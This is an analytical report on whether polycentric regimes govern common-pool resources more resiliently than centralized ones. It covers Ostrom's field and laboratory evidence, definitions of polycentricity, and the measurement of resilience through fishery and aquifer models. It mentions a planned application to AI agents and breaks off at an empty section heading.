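# Do polycentric regimes govern shared resources more resiliently than centralized ones? The evidence, and what it means for AI agents

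## Shared resources and the argument for many authorities

A common-pool resource is a resource from which it is hard to exclude users and in which each unit taken is lost to the others. Examples include groundwater basins, fish stocks, forests, pastures and irrigation canals. It is hard to stop neighbors from pumping an aquifer, for instance, and every liter they pump leaves a liter less for everyone else. A resource must have both features to qualify. A weather forecast doesn't, because although it reaches people who never paid for it, their use leaves no less for others, and neither does a loaf of bread, because the baker can easily withhold it.

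Scholars have disagreed since at least the 1950s about who should make the rules for shared resources. Some favor a single central authority, and others favor private owners. A third tradition grew out of the work of Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, and her husband Vincent. Scholars in this tradition favor many authorities with overlapping responsibilities, and they often argue that such arrangements cope better with shocks.

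### The arithmetic of overuse

Suppose eight farmers pump from one aquifer, and each has a ten-hour day to split between pumping and other work. Other work pays $5 an hour. An hour of pumping pays $23, minus 25 cents for every hour the group pumps that day, because pumping lowers the water table and makes the water more expensive to lift. If the farmers pump for H hours in total, together they earn H × (18 − H/4) dollars more than they would from other work alone. This gain is largest at 36 hours, or four and a half each. An hour of pumping then pays $14, and the group gains $324 a day.

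If one farmer pumps for another hour, she earns $7.63 more than she would from other work, and the other seven together lose $7.88. She doesn't bear that loss, so she pumps. The others face the same choice, and pumping settles at eight hours each, 64 in all, where no one would gain from a ninth. An hour of pumping then pays $7, and the joint gain has fallen to $128. That is three-fifths less than the aquifer could give them, although each farmer chose sensibly given what the others did. The example covers a single day, but in a real basin, pumping faster than rain refills the aquifer also leaves less water for next year.

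### Hardin's tragedy and its two remedies

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave this pattern its popular name in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herder, so he loses only a fraction of what he gains. He therefore adds the animal, and the other herders do the same, again and again, until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Economists had already described the problem, including H. Scott Gordon in 1954 and Harold Demsetz in 1967. As Ostrom pointed out in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Hardin emphasized that the users were trapped and that a solution had to come from outside.

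Some scholars concluded from the argument that the state should control most natural resources, and others that those resources should be privatized. Ostrom began her best-known book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), with this disagreement.

In theory, both remedies work for the eight farmers. An official could cap total pumping at 36 hours, or could charge $7.88 for each hour of pumping, the harm that an hour does to the other seven, and every farmer would then stop at four and a half hours. A single owner of the whole aquifer would bear all the losses, so she would choose 36 hours on her own.

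Both remedies also rely on demanding assumptions. The official has to know the $23, the 25 cents and the $5, notice when a dry year changes them, and want to benefit the farmers rather than herself. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom complained that theorists often took all this for granted, and that many of the recommended institutions were little more than stylized figures drawn from simple models. Private ownership is hard to apply to water and fish because they move. Eight farmers can divide the land above an aquifer with fences and still draw on the same water.

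Hardin's pasture also had no rules, a condition economists call open access. In many real commons, by contrast, a known group of people has long-standing rules about who may take what. Officials were often unaware of those rules. Many policy analysts assumed that only the state can create property rights, so they concluded that no property system existed where they found no legal documents. Ostrom added that in recent decades conservation policies have frequently imposed new central institutions on indigenous peoples, and that in some cases ecosystem destruction sped up.

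### Users who govern themselves

Ostrom discovered the wider evidence through a panel on common property that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in the mid-1980s. She recalled in the preface to her book that field researchers had already written an enormous number of case studies, scattered across anthropology, rural sociology, forestry, history and other disciplines whose members seldom cited one another. Her colleagues at Indiana University soon had a bibliography of nearly 1,000 cases, and later one of almost 5,000.

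Those studies and later ones established that some users of a common-pool resource, though not all, spend considerable time and energy working out rules. They give up some personal benefit to follow those rules, as long as they believe that most others follow them too. They also watch one another and give up some personal benefit to punish rule-breakers.

According to the theory behind Hardin's argument, none of this should happen. Rules benefit every user, including those who didn't help write them, so each user would rather leave the drafting to others. Policing has the same problem, since everyone gains when someone patrols the canal at night, but each user would rather someone else did it. People who could not stop themselves from overpumping should therefore be unable to write rules against it, and even less able to enforce them.

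Ostrom tested part of this in the laboratory with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Groups of eight volunteers divided tokens between a safe market and a shared one. As in the aquifer example, the shared total would be 64 if each volunteer played for himself and 36 for the best joint result. Volunteers who could not speak to one another put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face, they agreed on lower investments and often kept to them, though nobody could enforce a promise. In another version, volunteers could pay a fee to fine someone else, and they did this so often that the cost reduced the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the highest possible return after subtracting the fines.

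In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a similar game in ten villages whose people used local resources. In five villages the players could talk, while in the other five the experimenters announced a rule limiting everyone to the harvest that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. This is evidence against weakly enforced outside rules, which are fairly common in poor countries, but it has little bearing on strictly enforced ones.

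Games of this kind run for a few dozen rounds at most. Ostrom's evidence that self-made rules last comes from long-lived cases: the mountain meadows and forests of Törbel in Switzerland and of three Japanese villages, the irrigation communities around Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante in Spain, and the zanjeras, farmers' irrigation associations in the Philippines. She compared these with failures and fragile cases, including two Turkish fisheries, several California groundwater basins, a fishery and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka, and inshore fisheries in Nova Scotia.

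Earlier writers overlooked such regimes partly because they had a narrow idea of property. Many assumed that people who cannot sell a resource do not really own it. Ostrom and Edella Schlager, a political scientist, divided ownership into five separate rights to enter, harvest, manage, exclude others, and sell or lease any of these rights. Schlager then reviewed case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers. In 33 of them, the fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how; the other 11 had no organization at all. Fishers who could enter, harvest and manage were able to organize, and the right to exclude outsiders made them even more capable of it. The right to sell mattered less than the literature had claimed. Governance by the users themselves is therefore a third possibility between a state agency and a private owner, though a quarter of Schlager's groups had not organized.

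### The eight design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find the particular rules that separated success from failure. She gave up, because the cases contained too many of them: 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource, and 112 about what a user could take, when and how. She moved up a level and looked for what the long-lived regimes shared and the failed ones lacked. The result was a list of eight "design principles," a name that she later admitted had confused readers, since the farmers and fishers had not worked from any list. She suggested "best practices" instead, and the research center that she helped to found at Indiana University uses that phrase in the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*. In plain words the eight are:

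1. Boundaries: everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Participation: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: the people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offense draws a light penalty, and repeated offenses draw heavier ones.
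6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition: the government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested authority: where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller authorities operate inside larger ones, each with its own tasks.

These are regularities that Ostrom observed across cases, and whether they cause success is a separate matter. (Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, who later checked the list against more than a hundred studies, split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each.)

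A village that runs its own canal can satisfy the first seven principles on its own if the government leaves it alone. The eighth applies when the canal draws on a river that fifty other villages also use. The villagers know their own canal and can police it, but they cannot control people upstream. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* weighs the strengths and limits of completely independent local regimes, then argues for more polycentric governance, in which several formally independent authorities with overlapping responsibilities take account of one another under shared overarching rules.

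Later writers sometimes treat the eighth principle and polycentric governance as one idea. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls the eighth "the principle of polycentricity." The two are close, but a nested organization can have a single authority, as a ministry with provincial and district offices does.

### The claim as seven premises

Ostrom held that state, private and local control of a resource can each fail, and that much depends on how well the rules fit the place. This report examines a stronger claim, that polycentric regimes govern shared resources more resiliently than centralized ones, in which one authority makes and enforces the main rules for the whole resource. It also covers AI agents, which are software systems that use AI models to pursue tasks by taking actions, because researchers now propose using Ostrom's principles to govern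 them.

Spelled out, the argument has seven premises:

1. The regimes that scholars studied were polycentric.
2. What the scholars measured was resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a disturbance and reorganize while keeping essentially the same function and structure.
3. The polycentric regimes did better than centralized ones.
4. The form of governance caused the difference.
5. The gains exceed the costs of coordination and of unequal power.
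6. The advantage holds in a crisis.
7. The finding carries over to AI agents.

These are easy to confuse. When a village manages its forest successfully with no other authority involved, that is an example of community management and only weak evidence for a system of many overlapping authorities. Delivering more water in ordinary years doesn't show that a canal system is resilient. Judging resilience requires evidence of how the system performed after a flood or a drought. Farmers may also organize themselves mainly where the land is good and neighbors already trust one another. The land and the trust could then account for the results, and the same form of governance could work less well elsewhere.

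The first four premises together would support only the claim that many authorities did better in the past, and did so because there were many. Recommending the arrangement also requires premise 5, since a regime can protect its aquifer well and still spend more on meetings and lawsuits than the water is worth, or protect it mainly for the largest landowners. Premise 6 matters because resilience is mostly about bad years, when a central government is most tempted to step in. Premise 7 depends on whether AI agents resemble the people in Ostrom's cases in the ways that mattered there. Those people could talk to one another, knew who had cheated last season, and expected to draw on the same canal the next year.

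## What counts as polycentric governance

Premise 1 is that the regimes scholars studied were polycentric. This is easy to accept without checking, because most shared resources have more than one body with some say over them. If that alone made a regime polycentric, there would be hardly any other regimes to compare, so checking the premise requires a definition that some regimes don't meet.

### The 1961 definition

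The word "polycentric" entered political science through the study of cities. An American metropolitan area had no government of its own. Federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts each governed some part of its affairs, and reformers wanted to merge them into larger units. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren suspected that this "crazy-quilt pattern" had an order to it. They called the reformers' ideal of a single dominant center "Gargantua."

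The term "polycentric" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a 1951 book, he contrasted a directed order, in which a superior commands subordinates, with one in which independent people or firms adjust to one another under general rules, as buyers and sellers do in a market.

*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reprints the passage on which most later definitions build. The passage describes "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other," and writers often stop there. But according to the passage, whether the centers actually function independently or depend on one another "is an empirical question in particular cases." They form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account: they compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or use some central mechanism to settle their conflicts.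 An organization chart can show formal independence, but finding out whether the centers take one another into account requires fieldwork.

Vincent Ostrom conceded in *Polycentricity* (1972) that the 1961 article had seriously neglected Polanyi's general system of rules. The omission matters because, without enforceable rules, a water district that loses a dispute can ignore the result.

Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby (2019) define a polycentric system by two attributes. It has several decision-making centers with overlapping jurisdictions and some autonomy, and those centers choose to take account of one another through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. The article separately lists the conditions that help such a system work well. It had already appeared in Carlisle's doctoral dissertation, *Governing Complexity* (2018).

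The 2019 chapter *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (Stephan, Marshall and McGinnis) divides polycentric governance into eight dimensions, which Baldwin and colleagues sorted into structure, process and outcome. The four structural dimensions are multiple decision centers, their autonomy, their overlapping authority, and the overarching institutions they operate within. The two process dimensions are that the centers have several ways of adjusting to one another and that centers can easily enter or leave. The two outcomes are patterns of behavior that emerge from the centers' interactions and effective coordination that emerges across the whole system.

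### Five tests

The four structural dimensions and mutual adjustment can serve as tests of whether a system is polycentric. Low entry and exit costs probably help a system renew itself, but a river basin can have several independent authorities even if founding another is expensive. Leaving the two outcomes out of the tests keeps a system's results separate from its form of governance.

A polycentric regime has several centers, each of which makes and enforces rules about the resource. A center need not be a government office. Carlisle counts the "harbor gangs" of Maine lobster fishers as centers because they enforce their own unwritten rules. A charity that pays for patrol boats plays only a supporting role, however influential it is, because it makes no rules.

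Real autonomy depends more on practice than on the legal text. A ministry can hand powers to a district and still control most decisions through grants and heavy reporting duties. Nobody has established how much autonomy is enough for a regime to count as polycentric.

*Overlapping responsibilities.* At least two centers have responsibilities that affect the same resource, though they need not do the same job. *Seeing Polycentrically*, by Blomquist and Schröder, uses a lake as an example. Treating its water for drinking leaves almost no room for error, because a mistake could cause an epidemic, but managers of its level can work within a range and even experiment. It may therefore make sense for different bodies to do the two jobs. Blomquist and Schröder consider it another empirical question whether overlap helps on balance.

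*Shared overarching rules* are laws, courts or agreements that bind the centers. Thiel and Moser treat them as the foundation of polycentric governance because they enable citizens and producers to organize.

Mutual adjustment means that decision-makers take account of each other, and conflict is one way of doing so. Two water districts that sue each other meet this criterion, unlike two that pump from the same aquifer without ever looking at each other's records.

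The table applies these tests to polycentric governance and to four arrangements that people confuse with it. "Varies" means that an arrangement of that type can either pass or fail the test.

| Arrangement | Several centers | Real autonomy | Overlapping remits | Shared overarching rules | Mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decentralization: a higher level of government transfers powers to a lower one | Varies | Varies | Varies | Usually | Varies |
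| Community management: users manage the resource, perhaps as its only authority | Varies | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Co-management: users and the state formally share management | Yes | Varies | Yes | Usually | Varies |
| Fragmented governance: many authorities without effective coordination or shared rules | Yes | Usually | Usually | Often missing | Little or none |

Most entries in the middle three rows vary, so you can rarely tell from a regime's label whether it is polycentric. *Practicing Polycentric Governance* (Bruns 2018) lists co-management of forests and fisheries among its examples, but only some co-management meets these tests.

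### Four hard cases

If a village manages its forest under a single national ministry that approves every plan and can dissolve the village committee, the village has no real autonomy, and the regime is centralized, with local staff. If the ministry never visits and the villagers do as they like, the regime is community management, because nobody else exercises authority over the forest that the villagers would have to adjust to. Governance becomes polycentric only between these extremes, for example where a court will defend the villagers' rights against the ministry, and the ministry still controls logging permits or fire protection.

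A river basin with ten uncoordinated agencies meets the criteria of numbers, autonomy and overlap but not mutual adjustment, so it is fragmented rather than polycentric. *Bringing Polycentric Systems into Focus for Environmental Governance* (Heikkila, Villamayor-Tomas and Garrick, 2018) also separates polycentric from fragmented systems by how much the centers interact. But researchers need evidence to call agencies uncoordinated. When reformers called American cities chaotic, Vincent Ostrom replied that real chaos would hardly persist over time. Ten agencies with no joint committee may still watch one another's dam releases, copy one another's permits, and phone before they open a sluice.

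Vincent Ostrom called a system monocentric if a single office or decision structure has an ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force, and polycentric if none does. A federation where the center can overrule every region can therefore fail to qualify as polycentric, even if the regions have their own parliaments, budgets and water laws, because their decisions stand only while the center tolerates them. Ostrom thought the federalism of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison met the definition, because their constitution also bound the federal government and no government could change it on its own authority.

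Limited intervention power lets a center legally take over when a lower authority fails. Regions keep real autonomy the rest of the time if the law says when the center may step in and a court can enforce those terms. A center that could overrule any region but hasn't done so for decades is harder to classify. Its regions may be free in practice, or they may write every plan with the center's approval in mind. Finding out which is true would require interviews and records of past disputes.

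In the fishery, a national agency sets the total allowable catch, the limit on how much of a fish stock may be landed in a season, and local committees work beneath it. Whether the fishery is polycentric depends on what the committees decide. It passes all five tests if the committees choose who may fish where, when and with what gear, the agency cannot reverse those choices as long as the catch stays within the total, and each side changes its plans in response to the other's. This holds even though one body sets the most important number. If the committees only give advice, or divide up the quota by a national formula, the fishery is centralized.

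### What a study of local management can show

Researchers have far more evidence on decentralization and on management by users than on regimes that clearly pass the tests for polycentric governance. The World Resources Institute counted 60 countries by 2003 in which decentralization was an important part of natural resource policy. In *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes*, Andersson and Ostrom (2007) criticized studies of these reforms because they often looked only at local institutions and left out ministries, international organizations, private associations and the relations among them. A study of polycentric governance needs to include these.

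Their opening example comes from Bolivia, which decentralized its forest policy in 1996. In the municipality of San Rafael, where illegal loggers had sometimes exchanged gunfire over timber, the mayor used his new powers to create a 220,000-hectare reserve and a monitoring system. In Samaipata, the municipal government also gained power and money, but the local elite spent the money on the town and tourism, and most rural people saw no improvement. The two cases show that decentralization can go well or badly, but not whether either municipality was part of a polycentric regime. That depends on what the national forest authorities, landowners' groups and courts were doing at the time, and whether any of them could check the mayor.

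Schlager's 33 organized groups of fishers are good evidence that users can make rules. But they are evidence about polycentric governance only where another authority also had a say over the same fish and took account of the groups' rules.

The opposite mistake is to call a regime polycentric because it has many offices. A centralized regime can also have many district branches and advisory boards. Bruns points out that even apparent hierarchies contain many officials with considerable discretion to help or hinder a change. Vincent Ostrom described how a hierarchy can come to look polycentric when it breaks down. Superiors have too much to decide, subordinates send them flattering reports, and the superiors lose control. Branch managers in a ministry like this may do much as they please, but no rule protects their independence, and a stronger minister could end it.

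If discretion of this kind were enough, almost every system would be polycentric. Heikkila and colleagues note that a loose definition would exclude only purely centralized and purely decentralized systems, and hardly any of those exist. They argue that scholars should instead measure how polycentric a system is. One study in the collection they introduce found that Colorado's oil and gas regulation was more polycentric in its rules on air quality than in its rules on where to put wells. Another found that Spain's water sector met more of the criteria for polycentricity than its electricity sector.

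Treating polycentricity as a matter of degree is more accurate, but it makes the main comparison harder. To say that polycentric regimes did better than centralized ones, a researcher must still decide where on the scale each kind begins. Researchers who sorted whole river basins into polycentric, fragmented and centralized types had to make that decision. According to *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance*, a discussion on the Ostrom Workshop's site, rigorous studies of the causes or effects of polycentric governance were still rare sixty years after 1961, partly because the concept is hard to measure.

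### Does effective coordination belong in the definition?

Scholars disagree about whether the outcomes among the eight dimensions are part of what "polycentric" means. Baldwin and colleagues report that some hold that a true polycentric system should be capable of producing effective coordination, while others treat this as a question to be tested. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, a set of lecture slides, defined the term in three steps: structure, process and outcome. Vincent Ostrom left performance out of the definition, writing that he and his co-authors had never assumed that all polycentric systems were efficient. He listed the conditions for efficiency separately: units of government that match the scale of the problem, cooperation on joint projects, and some means of resolving conflicts.

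The choice of definition can reverse a result. Suppose 20 river basins have many authorities and another 20 are centralized. Ten of the basins with many authorities coordinate well, and water tables hold steady in eight of them, compared with two of the ten that coordinate badly. Water tables also hold steady in 12 of the centralized basins. If "polycentric" describes only structure and process, and all 20 basins with many authorities qualify, their success rate is 50 percent, against 60 percent for the centralized ones. If the term also requires effective coordination, the ten that coordinate badly are excluded as "fragmented," and the polycentric success rate rises to 80 percent, even though no basin's outcome has changed.

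The second comparison is also unfair to the centralized side, because it excludes badly run regimes only from the polycentric group. Suppose ten of the centralized basins have competent ministries and nine of those hold steady. The good coordinators then do worse again, with 80 percent holding steady compared with 90 percent.

Andersson and Ostrom come close to this trap. They assume that a system will do better than a highly centralized or fully decentralized one if it distributes duties so that strengths at one level offset weaknesses at another. This is almost true by definition, since a system whose weaknesses are offset could hardly fail to do better.

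Those who want coordination in the definition can reasonably reply that "polycentric governance works" would be only partly true by definition and could still be tested, since ten agencies could coordinate smoothly while draining an aquifer together. But coordination is most of what the many authorities were supposed to find difficult. Including it in the definition also makes the claim less useful as advice, because a legislature can create independent water districts and a court to hear their disputes but can't make them coordinate well.

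Researchers can avoid most of the problem by testing whether authorities adjust to one another, regardless of how well the adjustment works. They can look for contracts, lawsuits, shared data and changes of plan before learning what happened to the water. Likewise, they should classify a basin as fragmented if its authorities ignore one another or have no common rules, not because of bad results alone.

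Under this definition, failures still count as evidence. Carlisle studied the Northern Reef of Palau, a Pacific island nation, where elected officials, traditional chiefs and conservation groups all help govern a fishery shared by two small states. He found that it was fairly polycentric by the two attributes but fell short of the advantages that theorists expect. He also cites da Silveira and Richards's study of the Pearl River basin in China, which analyzed the basin as a polycentric system. The system gave its members few incentives to cooperate, and their fierce competition for resources weakened its ability to adapt. If the definition had required effective coordination, the Pearl River system would have counted as merely fragmented, not as evidence against polycentric governance.

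## What resilience means and how it is measured

One premise of the claim that polycentric regimes are more resilient than centralized ones is that the scholars behind it measured resilience. But many of them recorded something simpler, such as how many people kept the rules. Writers also use "resilience" to mean at least four things: speed of recovery, the size of shock a system survives, the ability to adapt, and robustness.

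### Speed of return and size of shock

The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the conifer forests of eastern Canada, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and the 1970s and was extremely rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature balsam fir. This made room for spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise have crowded out, and young fir grew up among them. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, by the ecologist Holling (1973), used this forest to distinguish two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one: stability, the ability to return quickly to a steady state, and resilience, the ability to absorb change and persist. The forest had little stability but enormous resilience, and Holling argued that it was resilient because it fluctuated.

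*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling 1996) gave the two properties the names most writers now use. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system near a steady state resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to that state. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes and it begins to behave differently. For a ball resting in a bowl, steeper sides bring it back faster after a nudge, and a higher rim means it takes a harder push to knock it out.

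### A fishery with two harvest rates

Suppose a fish stock of size B grows by rB(1 − B/K) a year, where K is the largest stock the bay can support and r is the growth rate when fish are few. If fishers take a share h of the stock each year, growth and catch balance when B = K(1 − h/r). Near that level, each missing fish raises net growth by r − h fish a year, so a small gap closes at the rate r − h, and about 37 percent of it remains after 1/(r − h) years.

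Two regimes each manage a bay like this, with r = 0.4. The cautious regime sets h at 0.1, so its stock settles at 75 percent of K and has a return time of about 3 years. The heavy-fishing regime sets h at 0.3, so its stock settles at 25 percent of K and has a return time of 10 years. Both catch 7.5 percent of K a year, so they would look equally good to anyone who compared only their landings.

Now the sea warms and r falls to 0.25. The cautious regime's stock declines to 60 percent of K and stays there. The other regime takes 30 percent of its stock each year, but the stock can grow by at most 25 percent, so it declines towards zero unless the regime cuts h.

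If the heavy-fishing regime cuts h to 0.1 after two years, when the stock has fallen to 20 percent of K, the stock is back at 25 percent a little over two years later. If it waits fifteen years, the stock falls to 7 percent and needs another eleven years to get back to 25 percent. Recovery depends on how quickly the regime changes its rules, and its ability to do this in time is its adaptive capacity. Supporters of polycentric governance expect several authorities to notice trouble sooner than one would, while critics expect them to take longer to agree on a cut. Both could be right, and the result would then depend on whether noticing sooner saves more time than reaching agreement adds.

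In this simple model, the speed of return and the margin before collapse are the same number, r − h, so the two kinds of resilience are equal. The stock can also recover from any level above zero. Real stocks do not always recover. Before 1930, fishing fleets on the Great Lakes concentrated on lake sturgeon, on lake herring in Lake Erie and on lake whitefish in Lake Huron. High catches of each continued for a long time before the population suddenly dropped. Holling noted that none of these populations showed any sign of returning to its earlier numbers after fishing eased. This could be because fish have trouble finding mates when they are scarce. If a stock cannot recover once it falls below some threshold, a regime that cuts its catch a few years late may lose the stock permanently.

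### Robustness and its price

Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom (2004), in *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems*, define robustness, a term from engineering, as keeping some desired characteristic of a system despite fluctuations in its parts or its surroundings. They prefer the term to resilience for systems that people partly design, because it draws attention to trade-offs. A robust system usually performs less well than a less robust one in normal conditions, but its performance drops less under stress.

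The fishery has this trade-off too. With r at 0.4, the largest sustainable catch is 10 percent of K a year, at h = 0.2. The cautious regime catches a quarter less. When r falls to 0.25, the cautious regime catches 6 percent of K a year, while a regime that kept h at 0.2 would catch only 4 percent.

A regime that becomes robust to one kind of shock can also become more vulnerable to another. *Linking resilience and robustness and uncovering their trade-offs in coupled infrastructure systems* (Homayounfar, Muneepeerakul and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that tuning a system to certain disturbances almost always lowers its performance and probably makes it more vulnerable to other disturbances.

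African grasslands show how this happens. Herds of wild grazers used to pass through in intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survived drought and faster-growing grasses that dried out easily. Ranchers then kept cattle on the land at a steady, moderate level, and without the bursts the fast-growing grasses took over. The land produced more for a while, but a drought it would once have survived could now turn it into scrub. Holling found the same pattern in the budworm forests. Insecticide spraying in the 1950s and 1960s protected the trees and encouraged the building of more pulp mills, but it left both the forest and the economy exposed to a worse outbreak than any before.

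*Robustness of social-ecological systems to spatial and temporal variability* (Janssen, Anderies and Ostrom, 2007) observes that many long-lived systems have fitted their institutions to the particular pattern of variability they have experienced. An irrigation community that has survived centuries of drought has rules that work in droughts, but those rules may be little help when cheap pumps let each farmer draw water from a private well. *Institutional Resilience and Economic Systems*, an article on Elinor Ostrom's work, calls this problem "highly optimized tolerance" to specific sources of uncertainty.

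Some quantitative evidence supports the trade-off. *Confronting Management Challenges* (2011) used mathematical models of resource management and found that policies made robust to some parameters necessarily became more sensitive to others, such as economic ones. *Production and Robustness of a Cacao Agroecosystem* compared two strategies for managing cacao. One held up better against pest outbreaks and problems with pesticides, and the other against disruptions to management and production. Testing only pest outbreaks would therefore have made the first strategy look more robust overall.

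Polycentric regimes might avoid part of this problem if their authorities prepare for different shocks, because one authority could then cover for another that was unprepared. Ten water districts that have all planned for the same drought lack this advantage.

### Whose resilience?

The fish, the fishery board and the fishers can fare differently after the same shock. A board can keep meeting for years after the fish have gone. Fishers can empty one bay and move to the next, so their incomes recover but the bay's fish do not. Anderies and colleagues ask whether a system is robust if its ecosystem collapses but its people find another resource. They count the whole system as collapsed only when both parts collapse, but they say that people who survive this way have a low adaptive capacity toward the resource they lost.

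That definition is too lenient for comparing ways of governing one aquifer or one fish stock, because a regime could count as resilient even if it destroyed the resource it was supposed to protect. The condition of the resource should be measured separately, alongside the welfare of the people who depend on it. The institution's survival matters mainly as a means of protecting both.

Efforts to make a resource more resilient can affect its users differently. In *Governance and the Capacity to Manage Resilience in Regional Social-Ecological Systems*, Lebel, Anderies and colleagues (2006) ask for whom resilience is being managed, as well as the usual questions of what should be resilient and to what. In 2004, Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority raised the share of the park closed to fishing from under 5 percent to 33 percent. The change was meant to make the reef more resilient,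 but some commercial fishers lost income, and the federal government compensated them.

Sometimes nobody compensates the people a regime harms. *Social Ecological Dynamics of Catchment Resilience* (Adger, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes river basins in southern Africa where upstream water management leaves downstream farmers more exposed to extreme weather, in one case across the border between South Africa and Mozambique. Researchers who studied only the upstream users could conclude that the regime was resilient.

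Resilience can also be undesirable. A regime in which a few landowners take most of the water may survive every drought. Lebel and colleagues say that people who want to change such a system may need to weaken its resilience.

### What studies record instead

Shocks are rare and thresholds are hard to see, so researchers usually rely on proxies, which are easier to observe and which they expect to correlate with resilience. The table lists five common proxies and uses the warming bay to show what each can miss.

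| Proxy | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resource condition | The size of the stock or the height of the water table | One reading cannot separate a stock that is settling at a lower level from one that is on its way to zero |
| Compliance | How many users keep the rules | Every fisher can obey a limit of h = 0.3 while the stock disappears |
| User satisfaction | What users think of the regime | Both regimes land the same catch before the sea warms, so their fishers may be equally content |
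| Policy learning | Whether officials revise rules in the light of new information | A regime can revise its rules often and still cut the catch too late |
| Expert scores | Ratings by people who know the regime | Experts who never saw the regime under stress have to guess, and those who know how it ended may score it accordingly |

Resilience has many possible indicators. *Ecosystem antifragility*, a literature review, identified eleven for ecosystems alone. For communities, Adger and colleagues report that the most common approach is to look for resources, capital and skills that should help people cope, often by adding up what individuals say about themselves. They cite research on two flooded places in Britain that came closer to observing recovery. People there who felt they belonged to their community also reported greater well-being. But this is evidence about residents, and Adger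 and colleagues warn that a community's resilience is not the same as a river basin's.

Some of the evidence on polycentric governance measures a proxy for resilience rather than resilience itself. Lebel and colleagues examined environmental problems that members of their research network had observed or worked on, from the Florida Everglades to Chiang Mai in Thailand. They found some support for parts of one proposition, that polycentric and multilayered institutions help societies respond more adaptively. But they were judging the capacity to manage resilience, which they divided into the abilities to organize, adapt and learn. They did not measure how the ecosystems fared after a shock under different regimes.

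### Can anyone measure resilience directly?

Behnke (2024), in *Coping With Turbulence and Safeguarding Against Authoritarianism*, argues that a system's resilience "is not a measurable quantity." She says the word could refer to what a system has before a crisis, what it does during one, or its state afterward. She also sees no independent standard for comparing systems. Some writers compared countries by their Covid-19 deaths, but the pandemic also affected economies, mental health and trust in government. Finally, she argues that resilience appears only over the long term, so researchers can hardly run experiments on it.

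Behnke therefore studies six "resilience resources," conditions that should make a resilient response more likely. Diversity, redundancy and polycentricity are features of the system, while flexibility, adaptation and bricolage (improvising with whatever is at hand) concern how people act.

Her reasons are strong objections to a single resilience score, but they don't rule out narrower measurements. A researcher can measure how far a water table fell in a particular drought and how long it took to recover. These figures leave out a great deal, but they measure one system's response to one shock, and researchers can take other measurements.

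Resilience is harder to measure before a shock arrives. Homayounfar and colleagues did so in a mathematical model where officials tax resource users and spend part of the money on shared infrastructure such as canals. The system collapses if the officials earn too little and leave, or if it becomes unstable. A policy's resilience is its distance from the nearer of these two boundaries, averaged over 10,000 combinations of natural and economic conditions. They could calculate that distance because they had the equations, but they write that such boundaries are often difficult or impossible to identify in real systems. *Resilience assessment in complex natural systems* also reports a lack of concrete and simple ways to estimate resilience in real ecosystems. According to the US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016), a visible change in a system often reveals that it has exceeded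 its resilience, but the timing is hard to predict.

Counting resilience resources creates another problem for premise 2. Polycentricity is on the list, so a polycentric regime scores higher than a centralized one before either has faced a disturbance. Using that score to show that polycentric regimes are more resilient would be circular. Behnke's framework can avoid this because it treats whether resources lead to a resilient response as a separate question. But she says she derived the links between them mainly from plausible assumptions and existing theories.

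Behnke's own test covers Germany's response to the pandemic. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the heads of the sixteen state governments met 26 times, led by Chancellor Angela Merkel, and passed 111 non-binding resolutions. Behnke checked whether each state then put them into its own orders. The states adopted 78.6 percent in full and 10 percent in part, went further than agreed in 4.3 percent of cases, and ignored the rest. They agreed least about curfews, where only a third of the orders matched the resolution. This is good evidence that independent governments can coordinate in an emergency while keeping some differences.

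Behnke's study does not show that Germany was more resilient than it would have been under central control, because it had no centralized country for comparison and did not link the states' coordination to infections, deaths or economic losses. Behnke interprets a slight convergence in how strict the states were as a sign of learning. On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation fell from about 6 in the first lockdown to about 5 in the second, but political pressure or more similar infection rates could also have caused so small a change. In April 2021 the heads of government agreed to hand some of their powers to the federal level temporarily. Whether the system then kept "essentially the same structure" depends on how much weight one gives to a law in force for three months.

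*Principle 7* (2015), a book chapter, recommends polycentric governance to build resilience but acknowledges that studies so far have been largely diagnostic and have lacked predictive power.

### What a good comparison needs

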